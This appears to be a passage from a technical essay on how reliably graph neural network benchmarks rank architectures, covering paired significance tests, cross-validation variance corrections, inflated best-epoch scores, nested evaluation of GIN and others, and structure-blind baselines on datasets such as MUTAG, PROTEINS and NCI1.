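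Kotawala applied the rule to 40 comparisons among five language models on four tasks, and 11 of the comparisons failed it. All seven gaps of two points or less were unresolved, and every gap above five points was resolved.

With 10% disagreement, the rule gives $q = 0.35$ for GIN's 3.8-point lead over its GCN-like variant on MUTAG and $q = 3.3$ for its 2.5-point lead on NCI1. Its 0.2-point lead on PROTEINS would need about 196,000 graphs, so $q$ is below 0.01. This helps explain why, outside REDDIT, the order of the variants matched the theory most clearly on NCI1. The rule covers only sampling error, so it doesn't account for the upward bias of best-epoch scores.

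Several things can make a benchmark less informative than $q$ suggests:

- **Many comparisons.** Six variants form 15 pairs, so some gaps will look significant by luck. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% level by the number of pairs. Keeping 80% power then takes about 1.8 times as many graphs.
- **Related test items.** On MMLU-Pro, a language-model test with 12,032 questions in 14 subjects, Kotawala found four of nine neighbouring pairs on the leaderboard unresolved. Allowing for similarity within subjects raised this to six, and the requirement for one pair rose from 432 questions to 13,621. Social graph datasets could have a similar problem, since actors who work together can appear in each other's graphs.
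- **The wrong calculator.** Many sample-size calculators assume that each model has its own test set. Kotawala shows that a common shortcut for adapting their output to paired data gives only half the required number.

### What the "±" in published tables means

The "±" in the GIN paper's table is the standard deviation across the ten folds. It measures how much the score varies from fold to fold, whereas a standard error measures the uncertainty of the average.

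Most of this spread comes from the small size of the folds, so the "±" gives little information about the architecture. At 80% accuracy, sampling alone would make accuracy vary across COLLAB's 500-graph folds with a standard deviation of 1.8 points, and GIN's published figure is 1.9. On NCI1, the expected and published figures are 1.9 and 1.7. On MUTAG they are 7.2 and 5.6, a difference well within the error of a standard deviation estimated from ten numbers.

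The standard error is usually calculated as the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of measurements, which for GIN on MUTAG gives $5.6/\sqrt{10} = 1.8$ points. This assumes that the ten measurements are independent, but in 10-fold cross-validation any two training sets share eight ninths of their graphs. If an unusual group of compounds misleads the network, it will do so in most folds.

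Nadeau and Bengio, in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, derive a correction. Suppose $J$ fold scores each have variance $\sigma^2$, and any two have correlation $r$. The spread within one cross-validation doesn't include what the folds have in common, so the expected sample variance $S^2$ is only $(1-r)\sigma^2$. The true variance of the average is

$$\sigma^2\left(r + \frac{1-r}{J}\right) = \mathbb{E}[S^2]\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{r}{1-r}\right).$$

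The correlation is unknown. Nadeau and Bengio approximate it by the share of the data used for testing, which makes $r/(1-r)$ the ratio of test to training graphs, here 1/9. The corrected standard error is then

$$5.6 \times \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{10} + \tfrac{1}{9}} \approx 2.6 \text{ points}.$$

To test the correction, they repeatedly drew 300 examples from a letter-recognition dataset and compared two classifiers they had made about equally accurate. A test at the 10% level should find a difference in about 10% of these trials. The uncorrected test found one much more often, while the corrected test usually found one in about 10% of trials or slightly fewer.

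The correction matters most when researchers repeat cross-validation many times. Ten repeats on MUTAG give 100 scores. With the same spread, the naive standard error falls to 0.6 points, but the corrected one falls only to 1.9 because every repeat reuses the same 188 compounds. In an example from *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), one algorithm leads another by an average of 2.5 points over 50 splits. The p-value, the probability of a lead at least this large in either direction if the algorithms were equally good, is 0.00006 without the correction and 0.09 with it.

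The corrected figure is also an approximation. Nadeau and Bengio derived it for repeated random splits, whose test sets can overlap, unlike the folds of a single cross-validation. *Non-normal Limits and Joint Calibration of Cross-fitted Heterogeneity Tests* (2026) shows, for a different statistical use of folds, that the correction can overstate the variance. The uncorrected test always understates it when the folds are positively correlated. Bengio and Grandvalet (2003) proved in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation* that no estimator of this variance is unbiased for all data distributions. For GIN on MUTAG, the simple formula for 188 independent graphs gave 2.3 points, between the naive 1.8 and the corrected 2.6.

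A paired test on folds needs the spread of the differences between two networks' scores on each fold, which published tables seldom include. Instead, readers often check whether two scores lie within a standard deviation of each other, as Hu and colleagues did for MUTAG and PTC. This check can miss a real difference on a larger dataset. On COLLAB, the standard deviation of GIN's accuracy across folds is 1.9 points, but a paired test could detect a gap of 1.3 points if the two networks disagree on 10% of graphs.

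Their conclusion that the two datasets are too small still holds. The best of nine pre-training methods gained 3.1 points on MUTAG, well below the smallest reliably detectable gap of 6.5 points. On PTC it gained 5.9 points, from 62.4 to 68.3. At that accuracy, two networks whose successes have a correlation of 0.5 would disagree on about 23% of the graphs, so the smallest detectable gap is about 7 points.

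### Splits and random initialisations

Scores also vary because training starts from random weights. Repeating the training with new initial weights measures this variation, and averaging over the runs reduces it. But these runs all use the same split, so they don't measure how much the result depends on which graphs are in the training and test sets.

The clearest demonstration comes from node classification, which predicts a label for each node of one large graph. In *Pitfalls of Graph Neural Network Evaluation*, Shchur, Mumme and colleagues (2018) compared four architectures on eight datasets using the same training procedure. They trained each network 2,000 times per dataset, with 20 initialisations on each of 100 random splits. They also compared the standard split of three citation networks with one other random split of the same size. The table shows mean accuracy in percent, with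 the best network on each split in bold. GAT and MoNet are message-passing networks that learn how much weight to give each neighbour.

| Network | Cora, standard split | Cora, other split | CiteSeer, standard split | CiteSeer, other split | PubMed, standard split | PubMed, other split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 81.9 | **79.0** | 69.5 | **68.6** | **79.0** | 69.5 |
| GAT | **82.8** | 77.9 | **71.0** | 67.7 | 77.0 | 69.5 |
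| MoNet | 82.2 | 77.9 | 70.0 | 66.8 | 77.7 | **70.7** |
| GraphSAGE (maximum) | 77.4 | 74.5 | 67.0 | 63.1 | 76.6 | 70.3 |

The highest-scoring model changed between the two splits on all three datasets. GCN's score on PubMed fell by 9.5 points, although its standard deviation across initialisations was at most one point on either split.

This makes significance tests across initialisations easy to misread. In *GraphNetz*, da Costa and Modenesi (2026) trained networks from ten random seeds on the standard splits of the same three datasets and found 10 of 18 pairwise differences significant. On Cora, for example, GCN beat GraphSAGE by 1.2 points (p < 0.0001). Such a result is good evidence that GCN wins on that split, but much weaker evidence that it would win on another.

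*Learning Pseudo-Riemannian Manifolds for Heterophilic Graphs via Graph Signature* (2026) tested one method on five other node-classification datasets and found a standard deviation of 0.25–0.50 points across seeds on a fixed split, and 0.56–1.00 points across splits. Initialisation can still matter a great deal when some training runs fail. On one of Shchur and colleagues' datasets, 138 of GAT's 2,000 runs scored below 40%, which pulled its average down to 85.7% even though its median was close to those of the other networks.

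There is less evidence of this kind for graph classification, but it also shows unstable rankings. *Benchmarking Graph Neural Networks* (2020) found that the ranking of networks changed on ENZYMES, DD and PROTEINS, and attributed this to the small datasets and the randomness of training. *What Remains Without Leaking Test Labels?* (2026) compared rankings across three seeds in graph-level anomaly detection, where a model looks for unusual graphs. The rankings were similar overall, but the top three methods changed in two of the three pairs of seeds.

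Averaging over runs helps more when more of the noise comes from the runs. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) examines HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, about as many as MUTAG has graphs. Language models give varying answers to the same problem, and this usually adds more noise than the choice of problems. Comparing models on the same problems and averaging over many answers cuts the standard error of a typical gap to 1–2 points. Averaging would probably help graph networks less where splits cause more of the variation than runs do, as in the node-classification results.

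### "No significant difference" does not mean "equal"

Suppose one architecture really is three points better than another on compounds like those in MUTAG. If the two disagree on 10% of the compounds, a paired test would detect the difference only about a quarter of the time. With 19 disagreements, or about 10%, the observed gap must reach 5.9 points to be significant, so every significant result favoring the better architecture would show about twice the true gap or more.

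Combining datasets doesn't necessarily solve the problem. da Costa and Modenesi ranked four networks on each of ten tasks and found average ranks from 2.1 to 2.9. No difference was significant, and they concluded that the differences between standard architectures "dissolve at typical sample sizes". But with only ten tasks, two average ranks had to differ by 1.48 on the 1-to-4 scale to be significant, so the test could easily have missed a moderate but real difference.

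To show that two networks are practically equal, researchers need an equivalence test. They first choose a margin, the largest gap they would consider unimportant. They then test whether the data rule out a gap larger than the margin in either direction. At the 5% level, this requires the 90% confidence interval for the gap to lie entirely within the margin. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026) similarly says that researchers who claim a difference should state how large a gap matters and whether the uncertainty comes from tasks, runs or something else.

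Small datasets can support only weak claims that two networks are equally accurate. If two networks tie on MUTAG and disagree on 10% of the graphs, the 90% interval for the difference in their accuracy runs from −3.8 to +3.8 points. An 80% chance of confirming that two equally accurate networks are within one point of each other requires about 8,600 graphs, slightly more than the same chance of detecting a one-point gap.

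Under the same assumption, the 0.2-point gap between GIN and its GCN-like variant on PROTEINS has a 90% interval of [−1.4, 1.8] points. That would be enough to conclude that the two networks perform within two points of each other, but not within one. If they disagree on 20% of the graphs, the interval widens to [−2.0, 2.4] points and no longer rules out a gap of more than two points.

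## How much does the choice of training epoch change the result?

A network's accuracy on new graphs changes from one epoch to the next, so researchers must choose which epoch's accuracy to report. Papers on the TU datasets use different methods to choose, and some of these methods inflate the score, especially for networks whose accuracy fluctuates more. The choice can therefore create a difference between two architectures or hide a real one.

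### Five reporting rules

In 10-fold cross-validation, a network produces ten curves of accuracy against epoch, one for each fold. Researchers turn the curves into one score in at least five ways:

- Best epoch of each fold: take the highest point of each curve and average the ten values.
- Best shared epoch: average the ten curves first, then report the highest point of the average. Xu and colleagues did this for GIN and its variants.
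- Last epoch: fix the number of epochs in advance and report the accuracy at the end.
- Mean of the last epochs: Mialon, Selosse and colleagues (2021), in *GraphiT*, trained every network for 300 epochs and averaged its test accuracy over the last 50.
- Early stopping: stop when the results on separate validation data have not improved for a set number of epochs, called the patience, then measure test accuracy once. *Accurate Learning of Graph Representations with Graph Multiset Pooling* (2021) uses a patience of 50 epochs, and *Adaptive Canonicalization with Application to Invariant Anisotropic Geometric Networks* (2025) uses 100.

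Both best-epoch rules use the same graphs to choose the epoch and to measure accuracy, so they favour epochs at which the network happened to do well on those graphs.

Xu and colleagues disclosed their rule and argued that choosing settings on a separate validation set would be "extremely unstable" with so little data, since the validation set for MUTAG would have only 18 graphs. The concern is reasonable because accuracy on so few graphs is so noisy that chance largely determines which epoch scores highest. Averaging over ten folds uses all 188 compounds and gives a steadier choice.

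An unlucky choice of epoch on validation data may give a slightly worse network and a noisier test score, but that score is still an unbiased estimate of what the whole procedure achieves, unlike the score at the best epoch. Choosing the epoch by validation loss instead of validation accuracy also helps a little, and both of the early-stopping papers above do this. Accuracy on 18 graphs can take only 19 values, so many epochs tie. The loss also depends on how confident each prediction is, so it can distinguish between those epochs.

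Once a well-known paper has published best-epoch scores, any new method evaluated under a stricter rule looks worse beside them. *Universal Function Approximation on Graphs* (Brüel-Gabrielsson, 2020) adopted GIN's rule and compared its new method with the GIN paper's published scores, for example 93.3 against 90.0 on MUTAG. Each figure is also the best of several variants of a method, so the variant was chosen by its reported score too. In theory, the full method can approximate any function on graphs of bounded size. In the same table, a simplified version without this guarantee scored almost the same as the basic full version, with 92.8 for both on MUTAG and 76.6 against 76.9 on PROTEINS.

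Some papers use different rules for different datasets. *Graph Classification via Reference Distribution Learning* (2024) checks validation accuracy every five epochs, keeps the best network and tests it on held-out graphs. For MUTAG and PTC it uses GIN's rule instead, citing test sets of 18 and 34 graphs as too small. Switching rules doesn't solve this problem, because the folds in GIN's procedure are just as small.

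### How much a maximum adds

Suppose that late in training a network has stopped improving, and its accuracy fluctuates around a mean $\mu$ with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the values at $n$ epochs are independent and normally distributed, the highest of them is on average

$$\mu + e_n\sigma, \qquad e_n = n\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z\,\varphi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{n-1}\,dz,$$

where $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For ten epochs, $e_{10} = 1.54$. A network that fluctuates by 2 points therefore gains 3.1 points from the choice of epoch, and one that fluctuates by 1 point gains 1.5.

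If both networks have a true accuracy of 75%, the less stable one will score about 78.1% at its best epoch and the more stable one about 76.5%, so the less stable one will seem better. If the more stable network is really 1.5 points more accurate, its best-epoch score will be about 78.0%, and the two will seem about equally accurate.

Extra epochs add less and less, and $e_{100}$ is only 2.51. But researchers also choose other settings. On the molecule and protein datasets, Xu and colleagues tried two widths, two batch sizes and two dropout rates, which makes eight combinations. If all eight were equally good and each had ten independent epochs, the best of the 80 scores would lie 2.43 standard deviations above the mean.

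These numbers only illustrate the effect, because the weights change little from one epoch to the next, which makes successive scores correlated. A run of 300 epochs may therefore give far fewer than 300 independent chances of a lucky score. If the scores from ten epochs had a pairwise correlation of 0.5, the expected gain from picking the best one would fall from 1.54 to 1.09 standard deviations.

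The result also depends on whether researchers take the maximum before or after averaging over folds. Suppose accuracy in each MUTAG fold fluctuates by one graph, or 5.3 points. Choosing the best of ten independent epochs separately in each fold adds 8.1 points to the final score. If the folds fluctuate independently, their average fluctuates by $5.3/\sqrt{10} = 1.7$ points, so choosing the best shared epoch, as GIN does, adds only 2.6.

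### Comparing the best epoch with the last

If two networks tie at their best epochs but one is clearly behind at the last epoch, the likely causes are overfitting and instability. Expressiveness can't explain why the gap appears only at the end, because the set of graphs an architecture can separate does not change during training. Test accuracy that peaks and then declines suggests overfitting. If accuracy jumps up and down with no trend, the network is unstable, and its best epoch was probably lucky. In that case, averaging accuracy over the last few epochs gives a better estimate than using the last epoch alone.

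If one network were more expressive in a way that mattered for the task, we would expect a gap at both epochs, but differences in trainability or tuning could also cause one.

The GIN paper and GraphiT allow a rough comparison of the two kinds of score. The GIN paper's GCN scores are for its GCN-like variant. All figures are percentages.

| Dataset | GIN, best shared epoch | GCN, best shared epoch | GIN's lead | GIN, mean of last 50 | GCN, mean of last 50 | GIN's lead |
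|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | 89.4 | 85.6 | 3.8 | 82.6 | 78.9 | 3.7 |
| PTC | 64.6 | 64.2 | 0.4 | 55.0 | 54.0 | 1.0 |
| PROTEINS | 76.2 | 76.0 | 0.2 | 73.1 | 75.8 | −2.7 |
| NCI1 | 82.7 | 80.2 | 2.5 | 81.7 | 75.9 | 5.8 |

All eight scores are lower in GraphiT, by between 0.2 and 10.2 points. On NCI1, GIN's lead more than doubles because GCN loses 4.3 points and GIN only 1.0, as would happen if choosing the best epoch had hidden part of a real difference. On PROTEINS, GIN goes from nearly tied with GCN to 2.7 points behind, which would be consistent with overfitting or instability. However, 2.7 points is about the smallest gap that a comparison on PROTEINS can reliably detect, even if the two networks disagree on only 10% of the graphs.

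The two papers differ in more than the epoch rule. Mialon and colleagues used ten random splits into 80% training, 10% validation and 10% test data. For each method, they trained about 81 models with different settings, chose the one with the highest validation accuracy over its last 50 epochs, and retrained it on the training and validation data together. They also halved the learning rate every 50 epochs, so in the last 50 it was 1/32 of its initial value, which should keep late fluctuations small. Isolating the effect of the epoch would require both scores to come from the same training runs.

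Mialon and colleagues describe their rule as a compromise. They thought full nested cross-validation would take too much computation, and they expected ordinary 10-fold scores to overestimate test accuracy.

### Nested evaluation and the gap from published scores

Errica and colleagues did pay for a nested procedure. They compared five GNNs on nine datasets, with the same splits and the same node features for every model. For each model and dataset, they proceeded as follows:

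1. Divide the graphs into ten folds with equal class proportions, and set one fold aside for testing.
2. Split the other nine folds into 90% training and 10% validation data. Train the network once with each combination of settings, and keep the combination that does best on the validation data.
3. Train the network with those settings three more times on the nine folds, each time holding out a random tenth of the graphs for early stopping.
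4. Measure the accuracy of all three networks on the test fold and average the results.
5. Repeat with each fold as the test fold, and average the ten results.

Errica and colleagues chose the settings and the epoch without using the test fold, which took a lot of computing time. GIN had 32 combinations of settings, so each dataset took 320 runs to choose among them and 30 more to measure accuracy. The whole study took more than 47,000 training runs. They generally used a patience of 500 epochs, because a long wait makes early stopping less sensitive to fluctuations in the validation score.

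The table compares GIN's published accuracy with its accuracy under this procedure. Errica and colleagues did not test MUTAG, so its nested score comes from *Graph Representation Learning with Individualization and Refinement* (Dupty and Lee, 2022), which lists results from earlier work that used the same procedure. The nested scores for REDDIT are those without node degrees, to match the GIN paper.

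| Dataset | GIN, published | GIN, nested evaluation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | 89.4 | 84.7 | 4.7 |
| PROTEINS | 76.2 | 73.3 | 2.9 |
| NCI1 | 82.7 | 80.0 | 2.7 |
| IMDB-BINARY | 75.1 | 71.2 | 3.9 |
| IMDB-MULTI | 52.3 | 48.5 | 3.8 |
| COLLAB | 80.2 | 75.6 | 4.6 |
| REDDIT-BINARY | 92.4 | 87.0 | 5.4 |
| REDDIT-MULTI5K | 57.5 | 53.8 | 3.7 |

The nested scores are lower on all eight datasets, by about four points on average. The choice of epoch probably explains only part of the difference. If it explained the full 2.9-point difference on PROTEINS, the score averaged over folds would have to fluctuate by 1.9 points across ten independent epochs. If the folds fluctuated independently, each fold's score would have to fluctuate by about 6 points, or 7 of its 111 graphs. The difference is also no smaller on COLLAB and REDDIT-BINARY than on PROTEINS, although their folds are larger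 and should give steadier scores.

At least three other things differed:

- Training data. In the GIN paper, networks trained on 90% of the graphs. In the nested procedure, they trained on about 81%, because a tenth of each training portion went to early stopping.
- Tuning. Xu and colleagues chose one group of settings for all ten folds and always used five layers. Errica and colleagues chose settings separately for each fold, using a much smaller validation set, and also tried shallower networks.
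- Features. On IMDB and COLLAB, the GIN paper treats each possible degree as a separate category. Errica and colleagues note that this improves accuracy but doesn't carry over to degrees absent from the training data. On COLLAB, they found almost the same accuracy for GIN with degrees (75.6) and without (75.9), so access to the degree alone can't explain the gap there, though the way of encoding it might.

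Errica and colleagues also provide cleaner evidence from their own runs, where the code and features were the same. They plotted each model's average validation accuracy next to its test accuracy, and the validation accuracy was always equal or higher.

Inflated scores distort a comparison less when every network benefits equally. Xu and colleagues trained their GraphSAGE-like variant themselves and chose its epoch the same way as GIN's. But for DGCNN, a GNN that sorts the nodes before its readout, they copied the accuracy from the DGCNN paper, which reports test accuracy. The next table shows GIN's lead over each network in percentage points, first in the GIN paper and then under nested evaluation.

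| Dataset | Lead over GraphSAGE, GIN paper | Lead over GraphSAGE, nested | Lead over DGCNN, GIN paper | Lead over DGCNN, nested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROTEINS | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| NCI1 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 8.3 | 3.6 |
| IMDB-BINARY | 2.8 | 2.4 | 5.1 | 2.0 |
| IMDB-MULTI | 1.4 | 0.9 | 4.5 | 2.9 |
| COLLAB | – | 1.7 | 6.5 | 4.4 |

GIN's lead over GraphSAGE changed by at most one point, although both networks' scores fell. GIN's average lead over DGCNN fell from 5.0 points to 2.7. This suggests that best-epoch scores distort comparisons between papers more than comparisons within one. The evidence is rough, because the two studies used different versions of GraphSAGE and better tuning may have helped DGCNN, which scored two points higher on NCI1 in the re-run than in its original paper.

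Dupty and Lee's own results show how much the choice of reference score can matter. They built a network that is more expressive than the 1-WL test. It gives selected nodes a distinctive state, one at a time, and then runs message passing again. They evaluated it with the nested procedure on six datasets:

| Dataset | GIN, nested evaluation | Dupty and Lee's network, nested evaluation | GIN, published |
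|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | 84.7 | 88.7 | 89.4 |
| PROTEINS | 73.3 | 75.5 | 76.2 |
| NCI1 | 80.0 | 80.7 | 82.7 |
| IMDB-BINARY | 71.2 | 73.7 | 75.1 |
| IMDB-MULTI | 48.5 | 50.1 | 52.3 |
| COLLAB | 75.6 | 77.7 | 80.2 |

On every dataset, the more expressive network beats GIN's nested score and loses to GIN's published score. The published scores would therefore suggest that the extra expressiveness slightly hurt performance. The nested scores are the fairer comparison, but they don't prove that expressiveness helped. Even the largest gap, 4.0 points on MUTAG, is smaller than the 6.5 points that can be reliably detected on that dataset at 10% disagreement. In addition, Dupty and Lee tuned their own network but took GIN's scores from earlier work.

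Nested evaluation removes the upward bias but not the noise. *Benchmarking Graph Neural Networks* kept validation and test data separate, and its ranking of networks still changed between runs. More runs have limited benefit. *Repurposing Unified Topological Signatures for Graph Representation Learning* (2026) reports 90 evaluations per model variant on MUTAG (nine seeds and ten folds), yet several comparisons were not significant. The same comparisons were significant on PROTEINS or COLLAB with only 50 evaluations.

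### Inconsistent results on ENZYMES

Differences in procedure can change accuracy by much more than the four points found for GIN. *Position* (Bechler-Speicher, Finkelshtein and colleagues, 2025) collects accuracies reported on ENZYMES over twelve years. The Weisfeiler-Lehman kernel reached about 52%. Early message-passing networks often exceeded 60%, even simple ones based on GCN. Papers from 2023 and 2024 often report far lower figures, sometimes below 30% for similar GCN-based networks, which is less than half what the early ones reached.

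One cause is how researchers split the data. Older papers typically used 10-fold cross-validation with the same class proportions in every fold, while newer ones often use repeated random splits into 80% training, 10% validation and 10% test data, which tend to be noisier. This noise can't explain a 30-point drop, because a single test set of 60 graphs has a standard error of 6.3 points at 60% accuracy, and averaging over several splits reduces it.

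Bechler-Speicher and colleagues think many recent papers use poor settings. As an example, they cite a 2024 paper in which Barbero and colleagues trained for only 100 epochs. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues consider this too few for a network to converge on such a small dataset, where each epoch contains few weight updates. With 480 training graphs in batches of 32, each epoch has 15 updates, so 100 epochs give 1,500. On NCI1, 100 epochs with the same split and batch size would give about 10,300 updates.

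A last-epoch score avoids the bias of picking the best epoch, but it depends on when training stops. If training is too short, an architecture that learns slowly will seem worse than one that learns quickly, even if it would eventually be just as accurate.

Node features may also contribute to the spread. Errica and colleagues gave their networks 18 additional measurements for each node in ENZYMES, and GIN reached 59.6% and GraphSAGE 58.2%. With the same features and nested procedure, DGCNN reached only 38.9%, and ECC, which learns separate weights for different edge labels, reached 29.5%. A low score on ENZYMES can therefore come from the architecture or the settings tried for it, as well as from the evaluation procedure.

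Bechler-Speicher and colleagues note that each paper uses the same set-up for all the methods it compares. This makes comparisons within a paper more trustworthy than those between papers. But if training stops too early for every network in a paper, their ranking may not hold once they are fully trained.

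## Do the benchmarks reward a model for using the graph?

If a model that doesn't use the edges scores as high as the GNNs on a dataset, even a fair evaluation on that dataset can't rank different ways of using edges.

### What a model can learn without edges

The simplest structure-blind baseline adds up the features of all nodes and passes the total to a small neural network. For nitrobenzene, the total is six carbons, one nitrogen and two oxygens. Dinitrobenzene has a second nitro group, which can be next to the first on the ring, one carbon further along, or opposite it. The three arrangements are different compounds with the same atoms, so the baseline gives them all the same label. A message-passing network can tell them apart after two rounds.

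But atom counts often partly reflect a molecule's structure. Naphthalene, with two fused rings, has ten carbons, and anthracene, with three, has fourteen. According to *No Metric to Rule Them All* (Coupette, Wayland and colleagues, 2025), the chemists who assembled MUTAG found that compounds with three or more fused rings tended to be more mutagenic. A baseline can pick up part of this pattern by counting carbons, which leaves less for a model to gain from using the edges.

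The baseline is also strictly less expressive than GIN. Two graphs with different totals have different 1-WL colour counts before the first round, so GIN can separate every pair that the baseline can. If the baseline beats GIN, the cause must be training or generalisation.

### Baselines against GNNs

Errica and colleagues evaluated a baseline that does not use graph structure, following the same nested procedure as for their five GNNs. The table shows accuracy in percent on the four chemical and protein datasets.

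| Dataset | Structure-blind baseline | Best GNN | Baseline's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| DD | 78.4 | 76.6 | 1.8 |
| PROTEINS | 75.8 | 73.7 | 2.1 |
| ENZYMES | 65.2 | 59.6 | 5.6 |
| NCI1 | 69.8 | 80.0 | −10.2 |

The leads on DD and PROTEINS are too small to detect reliably with about 1,100 graphs, so both results are best treated as ties. The lead on ENZYMES is borderline. If the correlation between the two models' successes is 0.5, only one model is correct on about 23% of the graphs, and the smallest reliably detectable gap is 5.5 points. The GNN's lead on NCI1 is far too large to be due to chance.

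Errica and colleagues gave two possible explanations for the baseline's success. Either the tasks don't need the graph structure, or the GNNs failed to exploit it, perhaps because of too little training data or unsuitable settings. An architecture that uses the structure better could score higher on these datasets only if the structure helps with the tasks.

We can't settle this from the scores alone, but the ENZYMES result suggests that GNNs are at least partly at fault. They had all the information the baseline had, and the edges seem to have made them perform worse. In 2024 work cited by Coupette and colleagues, Bechler-Speicher and colleagues found that GNNs use the graph even when it doesn't help with the task.

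A GNN's lead over the baseline is also ambiguous. Zopf calculated that atom counts alone would allow much higher accuracy on NCI1 than the baseline reached, so the edges may make the label easier for the network to learn without being necessary to predict it.

Two papers from 2019 found that much simpler models could perform about as well as elaborate GNNs. In *On Graph Classification Networks, Datasets and Baselines*, Luzhnica and colleagues found that a model that ignored graph structure, a one-layer GCN and a GCN with fixed weights were all competitive with networks that repeatedly shrink the graph between layers. In *Are Powerful Graph Neural Nets Necessary?*, Chen, Bian and Sun replaced learned message passing with fixed features computed from the graph in advance. A nonlinear network that treated each graph as an unordered set of nodes with these features matched or beat the GNNs of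 the time. The features included structural information, so this result suggests that simple structural information was enough, not that none was needed.

Some larger datasets have this problem too. *The Impact of Data Characteristics on GNN Evaluation for Detecting Fake News* (2025) examined two benchmarks whose graphs have node features from pretrained language models. On one of them, GossipCop, a model that ignores the graph structure reached 93.9% accuracy, compared with 95.3% and 95.5% for two GNNs. In synthetic tests with noisy or random features, GNNs led by up to 20%. GNNs can therefore gain more from the edges when the node features are poor.

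Node classification has similar cases. Ritzert (2026), in *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning*, collected results from 885 papers. On the Cornell dataset, the best structure-blind score in the literature beat every graph-based method in 57.3% of the papers that used it. This comparison favours structure-blind methods, because their score is the best from any paper in any year.

### Separating features from structure

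A structure-blind baseline shows how far the node features go on their own, but not how far the structure goes. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Graph Classification Datasets in Benchmarks for Assessing GNNs*, measured both on 16 datasets, using an extended version of Errica and colleagues' framework. They define two gaps:

- The attribute gap is the accuracy of a GNN with the real node features minus that of a baseline with the same features and no edges.
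- The structural gap is the accuracy of the best method that sees only the structure minus that of a small network given a single number, the graph's average degree. The structure-only methods are graph kernels and GNNs with artificial node features, such as degrees or random noise.

The table covers the eight TU datasets introduced earlier and two larger ones, HIV and PPA. HIV has 41,127 compounds, labelled by whether they inhibit the virus, and PPA has 158,100 protein networks in 37 classes. All figures are accuracies or differences in percentage points. The gaps were calculated before rounding. The social datasets have no real node features, so they have no attribute gap.

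| Dataset | Features, no edges | Best GNN with features | Attribute gap | Average degree only | Best structure-only method | Structural gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | 83.7 | 84.1 | 0.4 | 79.2 | 86.7 | 7.5 |
| PROTEINS | 74.2 | 73.3 | −1.0 | 61.0 | 72.5 | 11.6 |
| DD | 76.1 | 72.2 | −3.9 | 62.3 | 64.0 | 1.7 |
| ENZYMES | 29.7 | 41.8 | 12.1 | 17.6 | 28.3 | 10.8 |
| NCI1 | 66.8 | 80.5 | 13.8 | 50.6 | 75.6 | 25.0 |
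| IMDB-BINARY | – | – | – | 70.6 | 70.8 | 0.2 |
| COLLAB | – | – | – | 67.7 | 69.9 | 2.2 |
| REDDIT-BINARY | – | – | – | 58.3 | 89.1 | 30.7 |
| HIV | 96.6 | 96.9 | 0.3 | 96.5 | 96.7 | 0.3 |
| PPA | 20.1 | 24.1 | 3.9 | 9.3 | 66.7 | 57.4 |

Li and colleagues set a threshold of ten points and concluded that about half of the 16 datasets may not separate GNNs from simple baselines. In their results, neither gap exceeds ten points on seven of the datasets, including MUTAG, DD, IMDB-BINARY and COLLAB.

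On MUTAG and PROTEINS, features and structure seem largely redundant. On MUTAG, atom types alone give 83.7%, edges alone give 86.7%, and both together give 84.1%, but these scores are indistinguishable with 188 graphs. On PROTEINS, the corresponding scores are 74.2%, 72.5% and 73.3%. The structure carries information about the label in both datasets, but a model that already has the node types gains little or nothing from it. A large structural gap therefore doesn't mean that a GNN with the usual features will benefit from the edges.

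The structural gap is also large partly because its baseline is very weak. On REDDIT-BINARY, the average degree gives 58.3%, but Errica and colleagues' baseline reached 72.1% when it could learn only from the number of nodes. Against that baseline, the gap would shrink from 30.7 points to about 17, which is still substantial and fits the earlier finding that sums far outperform averages on this dataset.

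### Synthetic data with a known answer

Real datasets don't reveal how much the label depends on structure, so Li and colleagues built some where they could control it. They chose a property of the graph and a target correlation $r$ between that property and the label. With one property, the underlying score is

$$y = \sigma\left(r\,x + \sqrt{1-r^2}\;z\right),$$

where $x$ is the property on a standard scale, $z$ is random noise and $\sigma$ sets the overall spread. They rounded $y$ to a class and generated random graphs with the matching values of $x$. A correlation of 0.9 makes the property responsible for 81% of the variation in $y$, while a correlation of 0.1 leaves 99% to noise.

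They built two series of nine datasets, with 4,096 graphs in each dataset and correlations from 0.1 to 0.9. In one series, the label was correlated with the clustering coefficient, which measures how often a node's neighbours are connected to each other, but not with the average degree. The degree baseline did no better than guessing, while GIN's accuracy rose with the correlation. In the other series, the label was also correlated with the average degree. The baseline's accuracy rose along with GIN's, and the gap between them stayed small.

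Both series had the same number of graphs, so the gap depended on whether the baseline had access to the information that determined the label. The same may be true of real data. In most of the nine real datasets Li and colleagues examined, the number of nodes or edges had a correlation above 0.2 with the label, and often above 0.4.

GIN's success on the clustering series is compatible with the 1-WL bound. Message-passing networks can't count triangles in general, but 1-WL separates almost all random graphs, so the bound hardly matters here. GIN may also have used other properties that varied with clustering in these graphs. The experiment shows that the labels depended on structure, but not that predicting them required a more expressive network than GIN.

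Li and colleagues also predicted the separating power of datasets from 26 simple statistics. For real datasets, the predictions had correlations of 0.80 to 0.89 with the measured values. However, they divided each dataset into ten parts, then trained the predictor on 70% of the parts and tested it on the other 30%. If parts of the same dataset ended up in both the training and test sets, the predictor could succeed by recognising the dataset, so the correlations are weak evidence that it would work on a new dataset.

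### A single score for a dataset

A ten-point gap may mean different things on an easy dataset and a hard one. Li and colleagues therefore combine the two gaps into a score they call effectiveness:

$$\mathcal{E}(D) = \sum_{t \in \{S,A\}} \frac{|\delta_t|}{R_t^{*}\,(|Y|-1)} \cdot \frac{1-R_t^{*}}{1-1/|Y|}.$$

Here $\delta_S$ and $\delta_A$ are the structural and attribute gaps, $|Y|$ is the number of classes, and $R_t^*$ is the lower of the two accuracies used to compute each gap. The first factor is the relative improvement over the worse method. The second is close to 1 if the worse method performs at chance, and close to 0 if it is nearly perfect.

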